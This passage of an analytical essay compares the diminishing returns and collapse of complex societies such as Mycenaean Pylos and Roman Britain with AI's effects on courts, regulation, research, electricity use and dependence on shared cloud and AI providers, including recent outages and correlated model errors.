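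Some judges already use AI for other tasks. A survey sent to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in late 2025 drew 112 replies. Of the respondents, 61.6 percent had used an AI tool in their work, but only 5.4 percent used one daily, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). The shares among all federal judges could be quite different, because few judges replied and those interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

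Sarah Smith, a state judge in Illinois, has published limits on her own use of AI. She uses it to research law, organise complicated cases and test her reasoning against earlier decisions, but does not let it establish facts or decide how the law applies. National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift* reports that using AI this way leaves her more time to "actually do the judging".

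Her approach would shorten the ten hours of review in the invented example without removing the judge. The time saved would depend on how much of the review is judging. If sorting papers and checking citations take six hours, AI might save most of that time, but the four hours of judging would still double when filings double. To save more, a court would have to let AI decide some cases, and people who lost might not accept the result.

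Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which each party answers the other's longer filings with longer ones. Government agencies may suffer most, because they are the defendants in many immigration, benefits and civil rights cases and can't expand their legal staff quickly. A good AI summary may help a judge get through the longer filings, but nobody gains much from the added length.

### Rules that are cheaper to find, follow and write

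AI can also help governments find work to eliminate. Laws often require agencies to file annual reports, and these requirements can remain long after anyone needs the reports. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a tool that Stanford researchers used to search 500 million words of law from all 50 American states for reporting requirements. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take one person about 17 years of full-time work.

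If AI made it easy to find reporting requirements that no longer help, a government could simplify before a crisis forced it to, unlike Byzantium, which simplified only under that pressure. Officials would still have to check that nobody relies on a report, and legislators would have to vote to repeal the requirement. An old report on prison deaths, for example, may look pointless to the agency that writes it but matter a great deal to prisoners' families.

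AI could also increase regulators' workload by making compliance easier. Suppose a state requires 50 reports a year, each taking 20 hours to write, for a total of 1,000 hours. If AI cuts the writing to one hour per report, legislators who accepted the old burden could demand 1,000 reports for the same total writing time. At two hours each, reading them properly would take 2,000 hours instead of 100. Officials would probably leave most of them unread or have another AI summarise them.

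AI might make laws longer. Drafting time and the patience of those who must follow a statute put some limit on its length. With AI, a legislature could write separate rules for hundreds of kinds of business and expect each firm's software to find the ones that apply. Some of this detail would be useful. A bakery could receive a two-page summary of its duties instead of a 200-page code that also covers factories. But if only software can work out what the law requires, a small firm that loses access to that software can no longer be sure it is obeying the law.

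The effect of an AI tool that saves time on reporting depends on whether legislators treat the saved hours as a reason to remove rules or as room to add more. They would be more likely to remove rules if the law limited total reporting hours, or if each new duty expired on a set date unless they renewed it.

### Laboratories and the limits of testing

Tainter also sees diminishing returns in research, where later questions tend to need larger teams and more expensive equipment. AI might help by reading more papers than any person could or by suggesting experiments nobody had considered. But an experiment still takes as long as the cells take to grow or the metal takes to crack, and someone has to check the result.

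AI can help people write submissions faster than editors can check them, and this has already caused problems in publishing. Shah and Levy note that *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting them. Its editors attributed the increase to AI. Scientific journals are in a harder position because an editor can reject a bad story after a page, while a reviewer may need days to find the flaw in a plausible paper.

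In research, choosing better ideas to test may matter more than generating more of them, because a laboratory can test only so many. For example, a laboratory might test 20 possible drugs a year and usually find one that works. If an AI system suggests 2,000 more that are no better on average, and the laboratory picks 20 of them at random, it will still find about one. If the AI can pick out 20 candidates of which four will work, the same number of tests will yield four times as many working drugs.

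A laboratory's success rate can be a misleading measure of AI's benefit, because it can rise while the field as a whole finds fewer drugs. Suppose ten laboratories each test 20 candidates a year, with no overlap between them, and find one drug each on average. They then adopt the same AI system, which recommends the same 20 candidates to all of them. Each laboratory now finds four drugs instead of one, but they are the same four, so the field's total falls from ten to four. Each scientist has good reason to be pleased with the tool, even though patients are worse off.

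Laboratories can prevent the loss by sharing their plans, or funders can do so by reserving money for unusual projects. Repeated tests have some value because they catch errors. Counts of papers or successes per scientist would not reveal the problem.

### Electricity and the full account

AI saves hours of work, but it uses electricity both when a company trains a model and each time someone uses it. It also needs data centres, with their buildings, chips, cooling and power lines.

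In the court example, AI drafting saved 26,000 hours across 2,000 lawsuits, or 13 hours per lawsuit. At $20 an hour, those 13 hours are worth $260, which would buy 1,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 20 cents each. Two hours with a chatbot is very unlikely to use close to that much, so electricity alone would not cancel the saving.

The problem is more likely to come from the total amount of AI use. Much of this use doesn't replace earlier work, as with most of Sauve's 50 extra filings. Someone using a free chatbot has no reason to consider the electricity needed to draft another motion, or the clerk who has to catalogue it. If growing demand requires new power stations, other customers, including people who never use AI, may pay for some of them through their electricity bills.

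Coal and oil supplied the energy that supported Europe's growing complexity, whereas AI consumes energy. AI could still make up for this by reducing waste elsewhere or helping engineers find cheaper sources of power, but those gains would have to be larger than its own demand.

Evidence that AI had reversed diminishing returns would have to show useful results growing faster than the total resources used to produce them, including reviewers' time, electricity and the work of correcting mistakes. Courts would have to settle more disputes fairly for each hour spent by everyone involved, and laboratories would have to produce more confirmed discoveries across the whole field. The improvement would also have to last several years, because people take time to discover how much more they can file, demand or publish.

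Longer waits and larger budgets without better results would suggest that AI is not easing the load on these institutions. So would a growing share of AI use that only responds to other people's AI use, such as summarising unwanted AI-written reports. A state legislature could run a simple version of this test by counting its reporting duties and the hours spent writing and reading the reports, both before it adopts an AI tool and five years later.

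## One centre for many services, from the palace at Pylos to the cloud

A weaver whose only supplier of wool fails has to stop work, unlike an overloaded court, which can still decide some cases. In Late Bronze Age Greece, the palace at Pylos was a sole supplier of this kind for part of the surrounding region until it burned down around 1180 BC. A few cloud companies and AI developers now serve millions of organisations in a similar way, and several of them had serious outages between 2024 and 2026.

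### What officials at Pylos recorded

Pylos was the capital of a Mycenaean kingdom in Messenia, the south-western corner of mainland Greece. The kingdom had two provinces and perhaps 50,000 people. Its officials kept accounts in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek that Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952. They wrote on clay tablets that they dried but did not bake, so most did not last. The fire that destroyed the palace hardened about 1,000 of them, so the surviving accounts cover little more than the palace's final year.

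Differences in handwriting on the Pylos tablets point to at least 25 writers. The tablets are unsigned and contain no word for a professional scribe, so the writers may have been the same officials who ran the flocks, workshops and taxes.

The bronze accounts show most clearly how the system worked. Officials weighed out metal to named smiths, usually a few kilograms each, and expected finished goods in return. They listed several hundred smiths, many of whom had no metal from the palace at the time. Tin and much of the copper had to come from abroad, so a village smith would have struggled to find his own supply. One tablet records that bronze was to be collected from sanctuaries to make points for spears and javelins. Some historians see this as a sign of shortage or of preparation for an attack, though it may have been routine.

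Other goods went to the palace. Villages owed it fixed amounts of flax, the raw material for linen, and officials noted who was exempt. The palace also supported roughly 750 women and their children, who worked in groups at tasks such as spinning, weaving and grinding grain. Each woman received about 20 litres each of wheat and figs a month. Officials also listed who held each plot of land and measured the plot's size by the seed needed to sow it.

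All of this administration ended with the fire, whose cause nobody knows. No one rebuilt the palace, and Linear B disappeared along with the offices that had used it. Archaeologists have found far fewer inhabited sites in Messenia from the following century.

### How much of the economy the palace controlled

In the 1950s, soon after the decipherment, the historian Moses Finley and others compared Pylos with the great palaces and temples of the Near East. They pictured a central office that collected most of what the kingdom produced and shared it out. On this view, losing the palace would have stopped almost everything.

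Many later scholars think the palace controlled much less. The archaeologist Paul Halstead pointed out that Mycenaean farmers grew crops that the tablets don't record, such as beans and lentils. The tablets also contain little about the pottery and stone tools that every household used. Officials seem to have concentrated on a few goods that mattered to the ruling class, such as fine cloth, perfumed oil, weapons and chariots, and on food for the people who made them.

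One land dispute suggests that villages had institutions of their own. A priestess called Eritha claimed to hold a plot on special terms on behalf of her god. The damos, or local community, replied that the plot was an ordinary holding, which probably carried heavier obligations. An official recorded both positions, so the damos could evidently disagree with an important person about its land.

The narrower view also has a weakness, since officials may have recorded other goods on materials that burned or at offices that archaeologists have not found. But a complete record of every village's beans would have taken an enormous staff, and nothing suggests that Pylos had one.

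If the narrower view is right, the fire's effect on people depended heavily on their work. A farmer could still sow barley, herd goats and trade with a neighbour for a cooking pot. A weaver who lived on palace rations lost both her work and her food. A smith kept his skill and tools but needed another source of metal, perhaps scrap. Farming could continue without the palace, but survival was still hard, as the shrinking number of settlements shows.

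### Failing together and failing in sequence

Many services can fail at once in two main ways. In a common-mode failure, several independent systems break together because they share a weakness, as when every house on a street has the same faulty boiler. In a dependency failure, one system stops and those that need it stop afterwards, like the smiths without metal. A component that everything relies on is called a single point of failure.

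Sharing a provider can make services far more likely to fail together. Suppose three neighbouring hospitals have booking systems that are each down 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down at any moment is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, which comes to about 0.03 seconds a year. If all three run on one provider that is down 0.1 percent of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, they are down together for nearly nine hours a year.

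| | One particular system down | At least one down | All three down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 8.8 hours | 26.3 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| A tenth of downtime has a shared cause | 8.8 hours | 24.5 hours | 53 minutes |
| One shared provider | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. Even when 90 percent of each system's downtime is independent, the remaining tenth makes the joint outage about 100,000 times longer than in the first row.

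Each hospital loses the same number of hours in every row. Sharing a provider is dangerous because the hospitals fail together, leaving patients with nowhere else to go. For a shop that needs its payment, stock and delivery systems all working at once, a shared provider is better, because the shop is disrupted for nine hours a year instead of 26. Sharing does the most harm where one service could otherwise have stood in for another.

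### CrowdStrike and the same flaw everywhere

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows so it can watch for attacks from the moment a computer starts. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file format that had 21 input fields, when the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Tests had missed this since February because the test files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never checked it. The July file required a specific match there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

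The file was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In that time it reached about 8.5 million Windows devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was under 1 percent of all Windows devices, but the affected organisations included hospitals and airlines. Many computers kept restarting and could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of Windows machines were back online after five days and about 99 percent after ten, when the number online was within its normal weekly variation.

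This was a common-mode failure. Airline check-in desks and hospital computers stopped working because both had installed the same program with the same flaw, and neither failure caused the other. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, so an organisation with a mixture of systems would have lost only some of its computers.

CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. It now sends such files to a small group of machines first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected computers, and engineers had stopped the release there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company also gave customers more control over when they receive these updates.

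### How one empty record stopped much of Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its outage of 19–20 October 2025 began with a single empty entry in the internet's address system, which computers use to find one another. The entry was for DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the Northern Virginia region.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an accident between two programs that were supposed to back each other up. One had fallen far behind and was still applying an old list of addresses when the other finished applying the newest list and began deleting outdated lists. The slow program then replaced the new list with its old one, which the second program deleted as outdated. This left DynamoDB without an address, and engineers had to repair the damage because the automated system could not.

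They restored the address in about two and a half hours, but by then the failure had spread. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needed DynamoDB to renew its connection with each of them. When the database returned, so many servers tried to reconnect that their requests expired before the system could handle them, and new requests joined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

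New servers then started without working network connections because another system was also backlogged. Automatic health checks wrongly classified the missing connections as equipment failures and removed healthy capacity from service. Engineers had to turn off part of the automation to keep that capacity available. The main disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, roughly six times as long as the address was missing.

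ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Snapchat and the software company Atlassian among the businesses affected. The outage also left some internet-connected beds overheating or stuck upright, according to Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, in the Hindustan Times.

Rented servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But some customers in other regions could not sign in to AWS's control panel because their requests went through Virginia. Customers also could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support centre had moved to another region as designed, but a faulty account system blocked legitimate users.

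AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned to test how its server manager recovers under heavy load, the step that had turned a short outage into a long one.

### Microsoft's backups and the spread of a failure

In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, many servers shared the same flaw, and their failure spread to services that depended on them. Microsoft 365, which includes email, office and messaging services, sends its traffic through large groups of gateway servers. In July, Microsoft installed a fix with a hidden defect on these servers. Under certain heavy loads, the defect made parts of the software block one another until the server stopped responding.

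The update caused no visible trouble for more than three months. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna attributed this to the company testing mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. Microsoft said the gateway could have coped with that loss alone, but the Teams traffic and the busy hours in North America triggered the defect. As servers failed, their work moved to the remaining ones, which overloaded and failed too. More than 80 percent stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises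 for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Barriers meant to contain the problem also failed.

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from the afternoon of 12 November to the next afternoon in Britain. Engineers could not fix it by undoing the latest update, because the defect was months old. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), staff had to remove each server from service, restart it, install a patch, restart it again and return it to use. Some returning servers failed again under the waiting traffic. Microsoft found no permanently lost business emails and ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes.

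People reported problems in more than 70 countries. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) describes disruption at hundreds of hospitals, doctors' surgeries and community services in Britain's National Health Service, including cancelled operations and delayed cancer referrals. Some staff used paper records. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion, or roughly $16 for each of Microsoft 365's 430 million users. Any such estimate is uncertain because much of the delayed work could have been finished later in the week.

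The outage also affected AI services. OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the tools that connect their chatbots to Microsoft email and calendars. An assistant cannot answer a manager's email if it cannot reach the mailbox, even when the AI model is working.

Both Amazon and Microsoft had spare equipment and automatic switching, which presumably prevented many smaller failures. In these two cases, they helped the trouble start or spread. A backup has to connect to the system it protects, and that connection can also carry a failure. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller, more separate groups. This should limit the damage from one overloaded group, though it may leave each group with less spare capacity to draw on.

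### Three AI companies on one morning

On 3 September 2026, three competing chatbots had outages at the same time: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. Individual outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail together, according to *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026).

Claude and Grok began having trouble at about 6:30 a.m. Pacific Time. Claude recovered by 9:16, while Grok's problems lasted about three and a half hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from 7:43 to 8:17, and that OpenAI recorded a second period of errors later. OpenAI's status notice gives no cause. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, without explaining what went wrong there.

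Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic had leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips, earlier in the year. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the outage. SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not confirm a connection.

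As a rough calculation, if each service has faults 1 percent of the time and the three are independent, all of them will have faults together for about 32 seconds a year. The actual overlap lasted at least 34 minutes, which would happen by chance about once in 65 years. But if Claude and Grok failed for one shared reason, only ChatGPT's fault has to be a coincidence. Two independent causes would overlap for about 53 minutes a year, so a morning like this one would be fairly ordinary.

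The 1 percent figure is invented, and real faults may cluster during busy working hours. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions a theory that Claude and Grok users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but a routing error can happen without extra users. It also found no reported fault at the three largest cloud companies or at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, so a common cause for all three outages looks unlikely.

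An outage that summer is firmer evidence of dependence on a supplier. On 23 July, OpenAI's services had errors for nearly seven hours after a network maintenance failure at one of the company's infrastructure providers (OpenAI, 2026). Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic disrupted the network again.

The September outages also affected companies that build on other companies' models. The company behind Cursor, a programming tool that can use models from several developers, blamed the tool's problems on the failures of Claude and Grok, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Having several suppliers protected Cursor less than it would have if their failures had been unrelated.

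### When different models make the same mistake

An outage is easy to notice, but if several AI models give the same wrong answer, the people relying on them may take the agreement as confirmation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the possibility that institutions sharing the same models could fail together. Different models can also share weaknesses, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same training text.

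Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, comparing more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

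Some of this agreement may be harmless. A badly worded question can mislead any reader, and a mistake in the answer key makes two correct models look wrong in the same way. The study also predates the current models, whose mistakes may be more or less alike. But the result is a good reason not to treat a second model's answer as a fully independent opinion.

Suppose a benefits office uses one model to approve or reject 10,000 claims, and the model gets 500 wrong. A second model with the same error rate checks every decision. If the two models' mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 25 claims, and the office can catch the other 475 errors by reviewing the claims on which the models disagree. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 250 errors will pass unnoticed. The office would have to check some of the decisions on which the models agree by hand to discover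 this.

Sharing a model can therefore create a common-mode failure even when every computer is running normally. A second data centre would not help the benefits office, because the same model would make the same mistakes there.

### Are large providers safer anyway?

Large cloud providers can afford specialist engineers, spare equipment and security guards. A small hospital may have one server in a basement and one person who understands it. Moving to the cloud could therefore make the hospital's service more reliable, even though the hospital would then depend on the same provider as many other organizations.

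If 100 hospitals run their own servers, and each hospital's are down 0.5 percent of the time, each loses about 44 hours a year. If they all move to one provider that is down only 0.1 percent of the time, each loses about nine hours, and total downtime falls by 80 percent. But all 100 hospitals are now down at the same time, whereas with separate servers that failed independently, more than five would be down together for only a few minutes a year. Whether patients are better off depends on how much a neighbouring hospital with working servers could have helped during an outage.

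Organisations rarely publish failure records for their own servers, so it is hard to tell how often this trade is a good one. Famous cloud outages can also mislead, because a failure that affects millions of people makes the news, while thousands of separate failures on organisations' own servers do not.

Dependence on AI may also be shallower than dependence on email or databases. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that AI still usually speeds up an application's work and is seldom a core part of it. If so, an AI outage usually just slows work down, which fits the limited harm reported on 3 September.

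A second supplier can reduce the risk further. Yu recommends preparing to switch between models, though he notes that an existing conversation and login details cannot simply move from one to another. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) adds that different models give different results, so a company must keep testing its product with every model it might use. It suggests the simpler option of running the same model through another host. This protects against an outage at one host, but not against mistakes built into the model.

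Open models, which anyone can download and run, offer more independence. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it when the developer's service fails or the developer goes out of business. The hospital still needs suitable computers, electricity and someone to maintain the system. A small open model might be enough to sort messages for a day, even if the hospital would normally prefer a more capable one.

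A backup supplier must also have room for the customers who switch to it. Suppose two AI companies have equal traffic, and each can handle 20 percent more than its usual load. If one fails and all its customers switch at once, the other can accept only a fifth of them. Each customer may have tested its own switch successfully when nobody else was switching. To be confident that the arrangement would work in a real outage, the customers and suppliers would have to test it together or pay to reserve spare capacity.

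## How Greece lost writing and Britain lost its crafts

After engineers repaired Amazon's cloud in October 2025, its customers could carry on as before. But when the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Linear B script disappeared with them, and the next surviving Greek writing dates from the eighth century BC. Britain lost a wider range of skills after Roman rule ended there in about 410. In both places, many people survived the collapse, but much of their know-how was lost.

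### A script with one employer

About 6,000 Linear B inscriptions survive from Crete and mainland Greece. *Exploring Writing Systems and Practices in the Bronze Age Aegean* (Steele, 2024) finds that nearly all of them are palace accounts on clay. The largest group of exceptions is about 180 storage jars with short painted texts, many of which give names much as the accounts do. Later Greeks used the alphabet to scratch their names on cups and write dedications to their gods, but Mycenaean Greeks don't seem to have done either.

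Linear B developed from Linear A, an older Cretan script that people also wrote on offering bowls, axes and jewellery. Worshippers who couldn't read would still have seen writing at a shrine. Linear B had almost no such audience. Steele finds no sign that even people who delivered goods to a palace could use its records to prove they had paid, as people could in the Near East.

Spelling was so uniform across the palaces that the writers must have had strict training. No school exercises survive, but children's handprints on some tablets at Knossos, in Crete, suggest that a few started young. After the palaces fell, nobody needed the accounts, so trained writers had no work and no reason to teach children. The last people who could read Linear B would have died within a lifetime.

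This explanation would be weaker if Greeks had also written widely on materials that rot. Divers found a folding wooden writing tablet in the Uluburun ship, which sank off southern Turkey in the fourteenth century BC. Bronze hinges from Pylos and Knossos may come from similar tablets, but only seven were found at each palace, and they could equally come from boxes. If palace officials did write letters on wood, that would have ended with the palaces too. Widespread private writing would probably have left at least some names on broken pots, as it did on Cyprus.

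Linear B lasted 200 to 250 years and spread through several independent kingdoms, so a skill with a single use can do well for a long time.

### Why writing survived on Cyprus

Cypro-Minoan, the Bronze Age script of Cyprus, almost certainly came from Linear A, like Linear B. Cypriots later wrote Greek in a descendant of Cypro-Minoan that handled consonant clusters about as awkwardly as Linear B had. So Linear B's poor fit with Greek can't explain why it died out.

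Scholars cannot read Cypro-Minoan, but they can see what people wrote it on. Donnelly (2024), in *Cypro-Minoan and Its Writers*, counts around 300 inscriptions that probably record words, and more than 1,500 single signs on pottery. Others appear on tools, metal bowls, ingots and small clay balls. Clay tablets are rare. She argues that most writers learned outside schools, and that traders could have picked up the script by watching others mark goods.

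Cyprus also had ruined and abandoned towns around 1200 BC, yet people there kept writing. The contrast with Greece is clearest at Tiryns, a mainland palace town where Linear B ended with the palace. Donnelly reports three certain inscriptions there in Cypro-Minoan, the Cypriot script, and more than 50 single-sign texts. She links them to Cypriot traders and metalworkers, who still had goods to mark whether or not there was a palace.

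Cyprus may also have kept more of its trade through the crisis. This makes it hard to tell whether writing survived there because the shock was milder or because writing had many uses, especially since the same traders may account for both. The Syrian port of Ugarit gives Steele's explanation some further support, because its own cuneiform alphabet served mainly the city's administration and vanished when the city fell.

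By the middle of the first millennium BC, Cypriots were using their script on royal monuments, gravestones and gifts to the gods. One group, probably mercenaries, wrote their names and home towns on the walls of an Egyptian temple. The script eventually disappeared after the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled Egypt, annexed Cyprus at the end of the fourth century BC and made the Greek alphabet standard for official inscriptions.

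But the change took generations. Steele describes a shrine where worshippers used both scripts in the early second century BC, sometimes on the same pot. Cypriots lost a script without losing the ability to write, whereas Greeks on the mainland had to learn writing again, using an alphabet they adapted from the Phoenicians.

### What disappeared in Britain

Roman Britain had coins, good roads and workshops that sold to ordinary people. The archaeologist and historian Ward-Perkins (2005) singles out pottery because so much of it survives. Roman pots were well made and fairly standard, and even poor households owned them. He thinks western Europe did not reach this level again until perhaps the fourteenth century.

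Few new coins reached Britain after about 402, and people soon stopped using the old ones as money. Regular minting resumed only in the seventh century. Potters gave up the wheel and shaped simpler pots by hand for nearly 300 years. Builders stopped making walls of mortared stone.

Nails became scarce too. As a result, peasants no longer had hobnailed boots and families buried their dead without coffins, according to *Britain after Rome*, the London Review of Books' review of a book by the historian Robin Fleming. At Cadbury in Somerset, people in the fifth century dug cremation urns out of 200-year-old cemeteries and cooked in them, evidently because they still wanted good pots and could not get new ones.

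In *A Return to Prehistory?* (2005), Ward-Perkins rejects the word "recession" for Britain's post-Roman decline because whole industries disappeared rather than shrinking. Southern Britain had wheel-made pots and its own coins before the Roman conquest of AD 43, so when it lost both, it fell in some respects below its pre-Roman level.

### Households that no longer made things themselves

Ward-Perkins blames part of the damage on the earlier prosperity. In his book on the fall of Rome, he argues that a simpler economy, in which each district made its own goods and traded little, would have suffered less from trouble elsewhere, and that parts of it would certainly have survived (quoted in Laudator Temporis Acti's 2021 blog post *The Danger of Specialization*).

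When the roads become unsafe, a farming family that has always made its own rough pots can keep making them, but a family that has bought pots for ten generations has no older relative who knows how.

The specialists were just as vulnerable. Suppose a potter has to sell 2,000 pots a year to make a living and each household buys ten, so he needs 200 households. If coins run out and carts stop travelling, he may reach only 40 of them and sell 400 pots. He cannot live on a fifth of his income, so he closes his workshop, takes up farming and stops training apprentices, even though the 40 households still want pots.

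Fleming's 2021 book describes the loss of British crafts including iron and copper smelting, plank making, quarrying, tanning and commercial butchery, according to a summary in *School Notes* from Boston College, where she teaches. A review by the local society Peterborough Archaeology reports that these skills disappeared within a few generations of the end of Roman political and fiscal control.

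That timing suggests a chain of causes. The Roman state collected taxes and paid soldiers and officials, who spent their wages. When the state left, many craftsmen lost customers at about the same time. Boston College, however, says the reasons for the breakdown "remain unclear".

Scavenging may have made the loss of smelting skills permanent. Britain was full of old Roman iron that a smith could reheat and reshape, so people could manage for years without smelting ore. By the time good scrap became hard to find, the last experienced smelters in a district might have died.

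### Whether archaeology exaggerates the decline

Many historians prefer to describe the end of Roman rule as a transformation. In *The End of The Roman Empire*, Ward-Perkins summarises their view that the empire accommodated the newcomers largely in peace and that Roman culture took on a new form, and then disagrees with it.

This side has some good arguments from archaeology. Pots and stone walls last, but wooden bowls, leather bags and timber halls usually rot, so a skilled carpenter's work could leave only a row of dark stains in the soil.

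It is also hard to tell when people left Roman sites, because archaeologists date them largely by coins and pottery. Once these stopped arriving, a house that people lived in until 450 could look abandoned by 400. At Chedworth villa in Gloucestershire, radiocarbon dates show that someone laid a new mosaic floor after 424, decades later than expected. At Aldborough in Yorkshire, metal particles in river sediment suggest that people kept producing iron and lead well into the sixth century.

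The evidence from Aldborough makes it risky to say that smelting disappeared from all of Britain. It does less to explain the urns at Cadbury, because wooden bowls can't be used over a fire. Rich people could still get some imports at places such as Tintagel in Cornwall, so the decline in everyday goods seems to have been worst for the poorest people. The speed of the decline probably varied by district.

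### A formula for losing a skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a mathematical model of how a group can lose a skill even though everyone tries to learn from the best teacher. For each generation:

Change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- N is the number of learners in the group.
- α (alpha) is how far a typical learner falls short of the best maker. It is larger for skills that are hard to copy.
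- β (beta) is how much learners' results vary. If β is large, a few learners do much better than usual, by luck or by a good idea.
- ε (epsilon) is a fixed number, about 0.577, that comes from the shape of the curve Henrich used for the spread of results.
- ln N is the natural logarithm of N. It rises slowly, so each doubling of the group adds the same amount, about 0.69.

Suppose everyone on an island learns to weave baskets by copying the best weaver, and most of them end up less skilled than she is. If there are only ten learners, even the best of them will probably be worse than her, so the next generation will copy someone less skilled. Among several thousand learners, one is likely to surpass her and become the new model for everyone else.

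A skill holds steady when ln N equals α/β minus ε. If α/β is 7, ln N must be about 6.42, so the skill needs about 616 learners. If α/β is 8, it needs about 1,674. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

The table shows the change in average skill per generation when β is 1.

| Learners | α = 7 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| 616 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
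| 1,000 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,674 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 | +0.9 |

A group of 1,000 would slowly improve at the easier skill while getting worse at the harder one. The harder skill may not disappear completely, because people could settle on a simpler version that is easier to copy.

Linear B shows that a small group can preserve a difficult skill if it teaches carefully. Pylos had at least 25 writers in its last years. For 25 learners, the formula predicts that a skill will remain stable only if α/β is below about 3.8. Palace teachers may have kept the ratio that low by correcting mistakes before pupils could pass them on. Linear B ended because people stopped learning it, not through the gradual loss from bad copies that the model describes.

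### Tasmania and the critics

Henrich built his case on Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over about 8,000 years, Henrich argues, Tasmanians lost valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs. The island had about 4,000 people in the eighteenth century, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). Henrich attributes the losses to a population too small and isolated to reliably pass on its most complex skills.

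If all 4,000 were learners, then by the formula they could keep any skill with an α/β below about 8.9. A skill with an α/β of 9 would need about 4,550 learners. Isolation also made lost skills harder to recover. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* points out that small societies have fewer inventors, so they are less likely to rediscover what they have lost.

One objection to Henrich's model is that every learner in it can find and copy the best maker in the population. In *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, Baldini (2013) divided the population into groups with realistically small networks. In many conditions, total population then had little effect on average skill. The number of people each learner could observe and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more. A country of a million people could therefore lose a craft if each apprentice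 saw only one mediocre master.

Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies and how selectively people learn. For example, if everyone copied a parent instead of the best maker, the formula would become −α + βε, and N would drop out. With α/β at 7, the skill would then decline in a population of any size.

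The Tasmanian evidence is also open to other readings. Wood and fibre rarely survive for thousands of years, so it is hard to tell whether Tasmanians lost some of these tools or never had them. They may have given up others because they no longer needed them. They survived on the island for millennia, so a simpler set of tools was evidently enough.

Nobody can measure α or β for a craft whose last makers died thousands of years ago, so 616 and 1,674 illustrate the model and cannot serve as safety limits for real crafts. The more modest claim, that difficult skills decay when learners copy badly and have few good teachers, holds up better against the criticism.

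### When loss becomes likely

A skill is easiest to lose when few people practise it, one customer pays for it and newcomers can learn it only from a working master. Writing in Linear B met all these conditions. Cypro-Minoan may not have had many more writers than Linear B, but its writers worked for many different people, so no single failure could put them all out of work.

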